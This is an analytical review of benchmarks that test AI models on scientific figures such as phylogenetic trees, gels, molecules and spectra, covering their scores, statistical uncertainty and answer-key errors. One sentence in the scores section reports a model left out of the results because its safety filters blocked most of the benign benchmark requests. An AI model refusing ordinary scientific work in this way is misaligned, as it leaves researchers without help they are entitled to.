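VIALS is clearly closer to laboratory work than an academic exam is, although an exam is easy to beat on this point. The reviewers may also have recognized the style of VIALS from their other work on it. But about two thirds of the time, they said they saw that type of image less than once a week, so many of the tasks aren't part of the reviewers' daily routine.

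### Scores by type of figure

Lau and colleagues gave ten models the image and question without tools, and each model tried every task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first with an average score of 26.5%. The best models were right all three times on only about 17% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 is missing from the results because its safety filters blocked most of the requests.

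The table gives the percent accuracy of the four highest-scoring models and the average of all ten. The numbers of tasks are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic trees | 23 | 43.5 | 29.0 | 31.9 | 34.8 | 26.7 |
| Flow cytometry | 23 | 29.0 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 22.3 |
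| Gels and blots | 23 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 30.4 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Plasmid maps | 21 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 38.1 | 20.9 |
| Molecules | 20 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Protein structures | 21 | 15.9 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 15.9 |
| Cell counting | 23 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Other | 7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| All | 161 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 19.2 |

Trees were the strongest type for four of the ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Lau and colleagues call trees the strongest type for the leading models, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on flow cytometry and Muse Spark 1.2 on plasmid maps. Muse Spark's scores are especially uneven. It beat every other model on plasmid maps and protein structures but got almost nothing right in cell counting.

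The low scores for cell counting partly reflect strict marking rules. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the reference and agreed with human experts on 99.9% of 4,685 answers, so the judge introduced little error. But a count that is off by one is marked wrong unless the experts had set an acceptable range. Small error rates therefore add up, as they do when a model transcribes a whole molecule. A model that misses each cell 5% of the time would find all 20 cells in an image only 36% of the time. In one printed example, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly ignored the cells that touched the edge of the image but counted only five of the six that remained.

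The rule for lists is similarly strict, because one missing item makes the whole answer wrong. One printed molecule task asks which functional groups a drawing contains. Grok 4.6 named the ketones and the alkene but missed the alcohol, so it got no credit. A printed tree task, by contrast, asks for a single name. One type of figure can therefore require more demanding answers than another, even with the same judge and rules.

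Models' confidence ratings don't help much in identifying correct answers. When Lau and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, answers rated 4 or 5 were right at most 30% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave those ratings to more than 96% of its answers.

### How much of the ranking could be luck

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 12 points higher on trees than on molecules. With 23 tree tasks and 20 molecule tasks, the standard error of that difference is roughly

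√(0.435 × 0.565/23 + 0.317 × 0.683/20) = 0.147,

or about 15 percentage points. The formula treats each task as simply right or wrong, and averaging three attempts per task removes some of the luck, so the true value is probably nearer 13. Either way, the difference is about one standard error. Another set of 43 tasks from the same experts could easily reverse the order, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash the order is already reversed, by one point. For a 12-point difference to reach two standard errors, VIALS would need about 130 tasks of each type by the same formula.

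Lau and colleagues calculated the paper's error bars by resampling the three attempts at each task. The error bars therefore show how much a score would change if the model tried the same 161 tasks again, but not how much it would change with different tasks.

Eight of the ten models scored higher on trees than on molecules, and the average gap is 10 points. But all ten models answered the same 43 tasks. Averaging their scores doesn't reduce the effect of which tasks were chosen, so the 10-point gap could also be due to chance.

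If the advantage for trees is real, it may come more from how the images were made than from the branching diagrams themselves. The team generated its images of trees, blots and plasmid maps with software, and these three types have three of the four highest averages in the table. Generated images usually have clean lines and regular lettering, and a model may have seen many pictures from the same drawing programs in training. Seven types are too few to establish a pattern, and molecule drawings also tend to be tidy, but the tree score shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well models read a cramped tree in a published paper.

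The names at the tips may help models too. One printed task asks for the most specific named clade that contains both *Salmonella enterica* and *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. The correct answer, Enterobacterales, is the smallest standard group that contains both in current classifications, so a bacteriologist could give it without seeing the tree. GPT-5.6 Sol answered Enterobacteriaceae. Lau and colleagues attribute this error to the model judging by closeness on the page, but older classifications put both species in the Enterobacteriaceae, so the model may have answered from outdated knowledge. Lau and colleagues didn't run a text-only test, which would show how many of the tree tasks depend on the tree.

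### How many of the errors were reading errors

Lau and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. For every task that a model got wrong at least once, they had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose the main cause of the first wrong attempt.

| Cause of failure | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Range over ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting or measuring wrongly | 41.8 | 28.2–41.8 |
| Choosing the wrong value or feature | 14.2 | 12.9–26.3 |
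| Overlooking evidence | 15.6 | 12.0–20.7 |
| Misreading the figure's structure or conventions | 14.2 | 14.0–21.8 |
| Faulty calculation | 6.4 | 3.8–10.7 |
| Misapplying a scientific principle | 3.5 | 2.3–6.4 |
| Inventing a finding | 4.3 | 0–4.3 |

The first four categories account for 83–93% of each model's failures, and Lau and colleagues count these as errors in reading or interpreting the figure. They conclude that reading figures is usually the main difficulty and that errors in calculation or scientific principles are far less common.

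The classification can't support such a firm conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from the question, the correct answer, and the failed answer with the model's reasoning, without seeing the images. If a model counted 41 colonies on a plate that had 44, the classifier could identify the count as wrong but not whether the model had missed three colonies or misunderstood which ones to include.

The classifier's instructions also define these categories differently from the paper's main text. They discourage labels such as "raw perception" and describe most of the supposed reading errors as gaps in knowledge. The counting category, for example, is for cases of "not knowing that scientific rule of counting". The paper's example for this category is GPT-5.6 Sol's answer of five cells instead of six, which doesn't fit that definition because the model used the right rule but missed a cell.

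Two other printed examples seem to be in the wrong category. Claude Opus 5 calculated a molecular mass about 14 units too low because it left out a methyl group. Lau and colleagues list this as a faulty calculation, though they note that the arithmetic was consistent. Mistral Medium 3.5 took a symbol for one kind of contact between a molecule and a protein to mean another kind. This looks like a misread convention, but it is listed as a misapplied principle. Reclassifying these examples would raise the share of reading errors, but the classifier's definitions suggest that some of the 83–93% were gaps in knowledge. Lau and colleagues validated the judge that marked the answers, but they report no human check of the classifier.

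The runs with tools are better evidence that many failures came from misreading the images. Lau and colleagues gave seven of the models the same images in a computing environment where they could crop, enlarge and measure them. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up biology. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the better result for models run in two software set-ups.

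| | Without tools | With tools | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 49.1 | 31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5 | 35.2 | 17 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 | None |

The models that gained most from tools made about half as many errors with them, much like Anthropic's models on the older FigQA. Those models evidently knew enough biology to answer the questions once they could inspect the image properly. Part of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, since the runs with tools used between 10 and 432 times as many tokens. The surrounding software also affected scores, with GPT-5.6 Sol getting 49.1% in OpenAI's own coding program and 40.4% in another.

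Lau and colleagues still prefer to test models without tools, because an expert doesn't need them and the extra computing costs money. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, cost less than a cent per attempt without tools and 37 cents with them. The efficiency argument is reasonable, but the comparison with people is less convincing, because they had several minutes and the reference answer sometimes depended on measuring software.

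### Why other tests give a different order

DISSECT and VMMU both cover chemistry and biology, but their results differ on which is harder for models. In DISSECT, all 17 models in Kukreja and colleagues' main table scored lower in chemistry than in biology. In VMMU, all four thinking models that Dang and colleagues tested scored lower in biology. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The table shows these results with the tree and molecule scores from VIALS, in percent.

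| | Model | Chemistry | Biology | Level and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISSECT | GPT-5 | 71.2 | 78.3 | School; multiple choice or a number |
| VMMU | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 80.9 | School-leaving exam; multiple choice |
| VIALS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7 (molecules) | 43.5 (trees) | Professional; short open answers |
| VIALS | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 (molecules) | 29.0 (trees) | Professional; short open answers |

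The tests use different kinds of figures for the same subject. Kukreja and colleagues' chemistry questions include molecules and reaction mechanisms, while the chemistry examples printed in VMMU use tables. In biology, DISSECT has many labelled drawings of organs and cells, while VMMU's examples are pedigrees. The Vietnamese students also did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, so the biology exam may have been harder.

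Biology's lead over chemistry in DISSECT depends heavily on questions that models can answer without the figure. GPT-5 scored 51.2% in biology and 24.3% in chemistry from the text alone. If it kept all those answers when it received the figures, it then solved 62% of what remained in chemistry (46.9 of 75.7 points) and 56% in biology (27.1 of 48.8 points). By this measure biology is the harder subject, and the same reversal occurs for all 17 models, so the order of the two subjects depends on how researchers treat the questions that don't need a figure. The reversal doesn't show that biology figures are harder to read, because the questions left over in biology may be the most difficult ones.

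Kukreja and colleagues found that, of the biology figures in DISSECT, trees had the largest integration gap, the number of points a model gains by answering from its own description instead of the figure. This result can be consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's strong tree score in VIALS, because the gap is a difference between two scores and can be large even when both are high. For example, if a model scored 70% on trees from the figure and 77% from its description, and 55% and 59% on anatomical drawings, trees would have the larger gap and the higher scores.

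The gap for trees is also an average over open-source models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed model, and the closed models in DISSECT had almost no integration gap in either subject. The type of question could also affect the gap. In DISSECT, the gap rose from 5.1 points on questions that only required identifying something to 9.8 points on those that required several steps of analysis. If tree questions more often require analysis and anatomy questions more often ask for the name of a part, trees would have a larger gap even if the drawings were equally easy to read.

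VIALS is hard to compare with either school test because the levels differ. A pupil can show that they can read a simple drawing by naming its functional group, while a medicinal chemist may have to find every group in a steroid or compare a starting material with its product. Molecules could therefore be easy in one test and difficult in another that has larger drawings and harder questions, even if a model reads each bond equally well in both.

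VIALS contains no spectra, so it can't show where they would fall in the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.7% on the published spectra in SpecVQA, while its successor scored 26.5% on VIALS. But SpecVQA accepts numbers within 5% of the reference, whereas VIALS requires the exact value unless its experts set a range. A comparison would need spectra and the other figures in one test, with questions of similar depth and the same tolerance for numerical answers.

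### Newer models on the same tasks

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested newer models on the 161 VIALS tasks, giving them code and image tools (*VIALS-AA*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 61%. Again, the top model overall led in only some categories of figure, three of the eight.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 26.5% in the original paper. The newer models had tools, which usually raise scores. But a task counted only if the model got it right in all three attempts, which lowers scores, whereas Lau and colleagues averaged the three attempts.

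GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks in all three attempts and about three quarters at least once. The roughly 12% it solved only once or twice add between 4 and 8 points, for an estimated average of about 67–71%. Claude Opus 5 had averaged 65.8% with tools in the original study, so the best score seems to have risen by only a few points, although the two teams used different software. OpenAI's models improved far more, since GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged at most 49.1%.

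Artificial Analysis also published records of how models worked through some of the tasks. In one task, a model had to find protein spot 22 on a gel and estimate its mass from the scale at the side. The correct range was 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa, a unit of molecular mass). The image is only 412 pixels wide, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the centre of the spot as less than five pixels from the 50 kDa level. The printed number 22 is slightly higher, at about 53 kDa.

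GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right answer in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also got it right, in 18 turns, by measuring the scale and the spot separately and calculating a mass of about 48.7 kDa. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images but wrongly answered 50–70 kDa, apparently because it used the position of the label and its arrow instead of the faint spot.

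## Audits of what the tests cover and leave out

Humanity's Last Exam has had more systematic outside checks than most of the benchmarks above. It has 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 14% of which come with an image (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which makes the rival benchmark LAB-Bench, announced that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or misleading answers. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

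Phan and colleagues later published lower estimates, putting expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% for the whole test and 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count. The choice of rule matters because reviewers make mistakes too. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently reject 10% of correct answers, at least one will object to 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), but a majority will object to only about 3%. Comparing answers with the literature can also go wrong, for example if a paper that seems to contradict an answer concerns a different organism.

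### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Phan and colleagues kept a question only if leading models had failed it, and reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes the first filter, because a model that solves it correctly counts as having failed. If e is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and q is the share of sound questions that the models fail, the share of wrong keys in the finished test is about

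e/(e + (1 − e)q).

If 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and models fail all of those and 20% of the sound questions, then wrong keys make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%, of the questions that remain after the solved ones are removed. The share of wrong keys can rise in this way in any figure benchmark whose makers discard the questions that models solve.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Their experts approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many corrections changed only the explanations of the answers, so they don't affect scores. The gains in the table below imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change to the question or answer. In one case, the answer key gave the wrong brainstem location for damage that completely paralyzed the nerve that moves the eye.

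The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models, on text-only questions.

| | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

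The corrections reduced Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first among the four models.

All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results scored higher on the corrected questions than on the corrected test as a whole. The filter could explain this, since it let in questions with wrong answer keys even if models could solve them. The correction process could also explain it. Experts made the final decisions but could choose from repairs drafted by AI models, so some of the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. The 30–40 points that models gained on these questions may therefore overstate how much the old keys had lowered their scores.

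Suppose a share w of a test's keys are wrong. If a model would get a fraction a of the questions right under a perfect key, and matches a wrong key with probability m, its score will be

s = (1 − w)a + wm.

With w at 0.29 and m at zero, a perfect model would score 71%, and a 10-point difference between two models would shrink to 7.1 points. But m can be above zero, because a model gets credit when it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key. On a tree question, for example, both might judge relatedness by which names are closest on the page.

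These error rates don't apply directly to figure questions, because Zhai and colleagues' scores cover only text and the other two estimates aren't specific to images. But some of the faults would matter for figures too. In chemistry, 57% of the faults Zhai and colleagues found in the questions themselves were errors of notation or terminology that distorted the meaning.

Models' confidence may help reviewers find faulty questions. After Zhai and colleagues repaired badly stated questions, models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. On VIALS, though, confidence was only weakly related to whether answers were right, so low confidence would be at most a reason to recheck a question.

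The figure benchmark *OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how many faulty questions a check before release can catch. AI models wrote 7,923 questions about figures from cell-biology papers, and three annotators with PhDs in cell biology reviewed each one separately. The team kept only the 6,077 that all three approved. The annotators unanimously rejected about 16% and disagreed on about 7%. Requiring all three to approve is much stricter than a five-minute review, though all three could still make the same mistake.

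### Which figures and skills the tests cover

A benchmark whose answers are all correct can still leave out most of the figures that scientists use. *BioLoom* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the SpectrumWorld team) defines 73 figure types for labelling panels from open-access biomedical papers. They include bar charts, western blots, molecular structures, spectra, chromatograms and phylogenetic trees.

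They don't claim the list is exhaustive, and it has no label for plasmid maps or pedigrees, both of which appear in benchmarks. It does include chromatograms, which show the components of a mixture as peaks in the order they leave a separating column. Neither VIALS nor SpecVQA has a category for these. The list also separates phylogenetic trees from dendrograms, which often look the same. The dendrogram beside a heat map usually groups samples by similarity rather than ancestry, so a reader has to know which kind of diagram it is before interpreting a branch.

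Charts are far more common than these specialized figures. Yang and colleagues removed at least 10.8 million figures that contained only charts and kept 13.1 million others, so chart-only figures made up roughly 45% of the total. This share is approximate because an AI model assigned the labels. Of the figures they kept, 58% had more than one panel, so a benchmark of single, isolated figures leaves out a routine part of reading a biology paper.

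The next table lists, for each skill, the benchmarks whose published descriptions or examples include it. "Connections" means following which parts join which. A dash means that the descriptions considered here mention no such task, though one may exist. "n/a" means that the skill hardly applies.

| Figure | Reading a value | Applying a notation | Connections | Combining figures | Judging a claim | Recognizing an unreadable figure | Drawing or correcting |
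|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics diagrams | SeePhys Pro | FeynmanBench | FeynmanBench, SeePhys Pro | — | — | — | — |
| Structural formulas | n/a | MolSight, MolDraft, VIALS | MolSight, MolDraft | RxnBench | — | — | MolDraft (3D model) |
| Reaction schemes | RxnBench | RxnBench | RxnBench | RxnBench | — | — | — |
| Spectra | SpecVQA, SpectrumBench | SpectrumBench | n/a | MolPuzzle | — | SpectrumBench (signal quality) | SpecVQA (curve coordinates) |
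| Phylogenetic trees | — | VIALS | VIALS, DISSECT, VMMU | — | — | — | — |
| Gels and blots | VIALS | VIALS | n/a | OmniVCBench | OmniVCBench (partly) | — | — |
| Charts in papers | FigQA2, CharXiv | VIALS (flow cytometry) | n/a | OmniVCBench | OmniVCBench (partly) | — | — |
| Microscope images | VIALS (cell counts) | MicroVQA | n/a | MicroVQA, OmniVCBench | OmniVCBench (partly) | — | — |

A benchmark listed in the table may include very few questions on that image type. VMMU is listed for trees because of a single printed question, and VIALS has only 23 tree tasks. The table also gives every row the same weight, although experts who rated VIALS said they saw most of its image types less than once a week.

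Most of the entries test whether models can read values, apply notation and follow connections. OmniVCBench comes closest to testing whether models can judge if data support a claim. Models have to say what an experiment shows, explain it, and propose a hypothesis to test next. Another AI model marked the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the best model averaged 3.28.

That score is hard to interpret. The human annotators who checked the AI judge's marks didn't see the figures, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether it reads figures correctly. The source papers date from 2011 to 2017, and a model may have memorized their conclusions. The reference answers also rely on the papers' own interpretations, so Li and colleagues can measure how well a model explains a published result, but not whether it would flag a claim that the paper's data don't support. Testing that would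 require some false claims, such as a caption stating that a treatment doubled a protein's level beside a blot with equal bands.

Models need to recognize when a figure can't be read, because otherwise they may give a confident wrong answer. Lan and colleagues found that six of seven models never answered "unknown", even when they received no photo. For structural formulas, a program could create a fair test by shrinking a drawing of L-alanine until the stripes of its hashed wedge merge, which would change the right answer from "L-alanine" to "can't tell". Benchmarks rarely include such images, partly because their makers often remove them. Lau and colleagues, for instance, dropped tasks on which their experts couldn't agree.

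### Tree questions and the mistakes students make

Biology teachers have described many mistakes people make when reading phylogenetic trees, and tests for models could be designed around them. Gregory's list includes treating the order of the tips as meaningful and assuming that species separated by more nodes are more distantly related. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell describe "ladder thinking", in which a reader mistakes a row of living species for a line of descent. On a tree of animals, such a reader might conclude that today's jellyfish are the ancestors of insects rather than their relatives.

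A single question can rarely show which mistake a model has made. In the tree `((((A,B),C),D),E)`, drawn with its tips in alphabetical order, D is more closely related to A than to E, because the lines from D and A meet before either meets the line from E. A model asked which of the two is closer to D could wrongly answer E because E is next to D on the page, or because the path from D to E passes through fewer nodes than the path from D to A (two rather than three).

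Rotating one node puts the tips in the order D, A, B, C, E without changing the ancestry. The table shows the answer each method gives for the two drawings.

| Order of tips | Tracing the lines | Choosing the nearer tip | Counting nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | A | E | E |
| D, A, B, C, E | A | A | E |

A model that reads the tree correctly answers A both times. One that judges by closeness changes its answer, and one that counts nodes is wrong both times. Guessing could produce any of these patterns on one pair of drawings, but a model that followed the same pattern over twenty pairs would almost certainly be using the corresponding method. A program can generate both the drawings and the answers, so the key should contain no errors of judgement.

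The printed tree questions from VMMU and VIALS come nowhere near this. Neither shows whether models count nodes or mistake living species for ancestors.

A December 2026 search for tests of models on phylogenetic trees, limited to preprints posted since June 2025, found only VIALS. It missed DISSECT and VMMU, which also contain tree questions, so it probably missed others. The search didn't specifically cover circular trees, support values or equivalent trees drawn differently, and tests of these may exist.

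Recognizing different drawings of the same tree would be a particularly demanding test. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell point out that many published teaching examples have only three or four tips, which hides how hard it is to compare larger trees. They suggest showing students several drawings of one tree and a drawing of a different tree, and asking them to find the one that differs. This would work for models too. In `(A,(B,(C,D)))`, swapping C and D leaves the relationships unchanged, but swapping B and C makes a different tree.

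A circular tree has its root at the centre, and its first and last tips can sit side by side across a small gap even if their lines meet only at the root. A model that has learned to read trees from left to right could fail on a circular one even if it can interpret ancestry correctly. Testing it on the same tree in both layouts would show whether the layout was the problem.

Support values on a phylogenetic tree often show how frequently a clade reappears when biologists repeat the analysis on resampled data. If the branch leading to C and D is marked 38 out of 100, the clade was missing from 62 of the 100 repeats. A model that only says C and D are each other's closest relatives has read the branching correctly but left out how weak the support is. An open question about how certain the relationship is would test whether the model can read both the branching and the support value, whereas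 a question only about D's closest relative would accept the incomplete answer.

### Two-dimensional NMR and stereochemistry

A two-dimensional NMR spectrum shows scattered spots on a plot with both axes in ppm, and each spot marks a pair of nuclei that are connected in some way. Su and colleagues included one kind, HSQC, among the plotted spectra in their earlier design. The December search didn't cover two-dimensional NMR, so other tests of it may exist.

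An HSQC spectrum links carbons to their own hydrogens, while an HMBC spectrum usually links them to hydrogens two or three bonds away, which helps a chemist join fragments. In the ester example, the carbon double-bonded to oxygen would normally have two HMBC spots in ethyl acetate, one from the CH₃ beside it and one from the CH₂ across the oxygen. In methyl propanoate it would have three, because all three groups of hydrogens are within three bonds. A model could tell the two esters apart by finding that carbon's row and counting its spots. This takes reading, assignment and some assembly, but very little calculation.

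Stereochemistry has much better coverage. RxnBench uses mirror images as wrong answers, MolSight reports accuracy separately for drawings with stereochemical marks, and MolDraft checks every stereocentre. These tests show whether a model got a molecule right, but they don't separately test whether it understands which changes to a drawing matter.

Altered copies of one drawing would test this directly. Starting with L-alanine, a program can make three more versions:

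- Turning the drawing upside down on the page leaves it as L-alanine.
- Flipping it left to right, without changing the wedge, makes it D-alanine.
- Flipping it and also changing the hashed wedge to a solid one makes it L-alanine again, seen from behind.

A model that always names the familiar form, L-alanine, would be wrong on the second version. One that reports a change whenever the wedge's style changes would be wrong on the second and third. As with the trees, the program supplies every correct answer in advance. The search didn't cover tests of this kind either.

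In Bio-VQA, Rayeed and colleagues found that stronger models also confuse left and right in photographs, often identifying the correct part of an organism but choosing the wrong side. Scores on these questions had little relation to scores on the rest of the benchmark, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it can tell left from right. It is unknown whether the same models also confuse mirror-image molecules, because photographs don't contain the wedge bonds that distinguish those molecules in drawings.

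### Narrow tests and broad ones

A benchmark with many kinds of figure has few questions about each. Only 23 of the 161 VIALS tasks are about trees, so a score of 50% on them would have a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 4 if all 161 were about trees. A test made up only of trees would not measure how well a model reads gels or molecules, but it could establish whether the model reads trees better than the previous version did.

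A large test with some wrong answer keys can be more likely to rank the better model first than a small test whose keys are all correct. Suppose one model can answer 80% of the questions and another 70%. On 100 questions with correct keys, the expected gap is 10 points, or 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. On 1,000 questions, 20% of which have wrong keys that neither model matches, the expected gap shrinks to 8 points but is 3.7 standard errors.

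Errors in the answer key make the scores a misleading measure of how good each model is, because the better one would score about 64%. Adding more questions would not fix that. The ranking also becomes unreliable if one model matches the wrong keys more often than the other, or if both models are so good that most of their recorded mistakes are errors in the key.

A small, well-checked test is most useful for finding out whether a model has a particular skill. Pairs of rotated trees or altered molecules are easy to generate and have reliable answer keys, but drawings made by a program are tidier than those in journals. Some published trees already have answer keys too, because biologists sometimes deposit a tree's Newick file with the paper. A team could check that each published picture matches its file, then ask the same questions about it.
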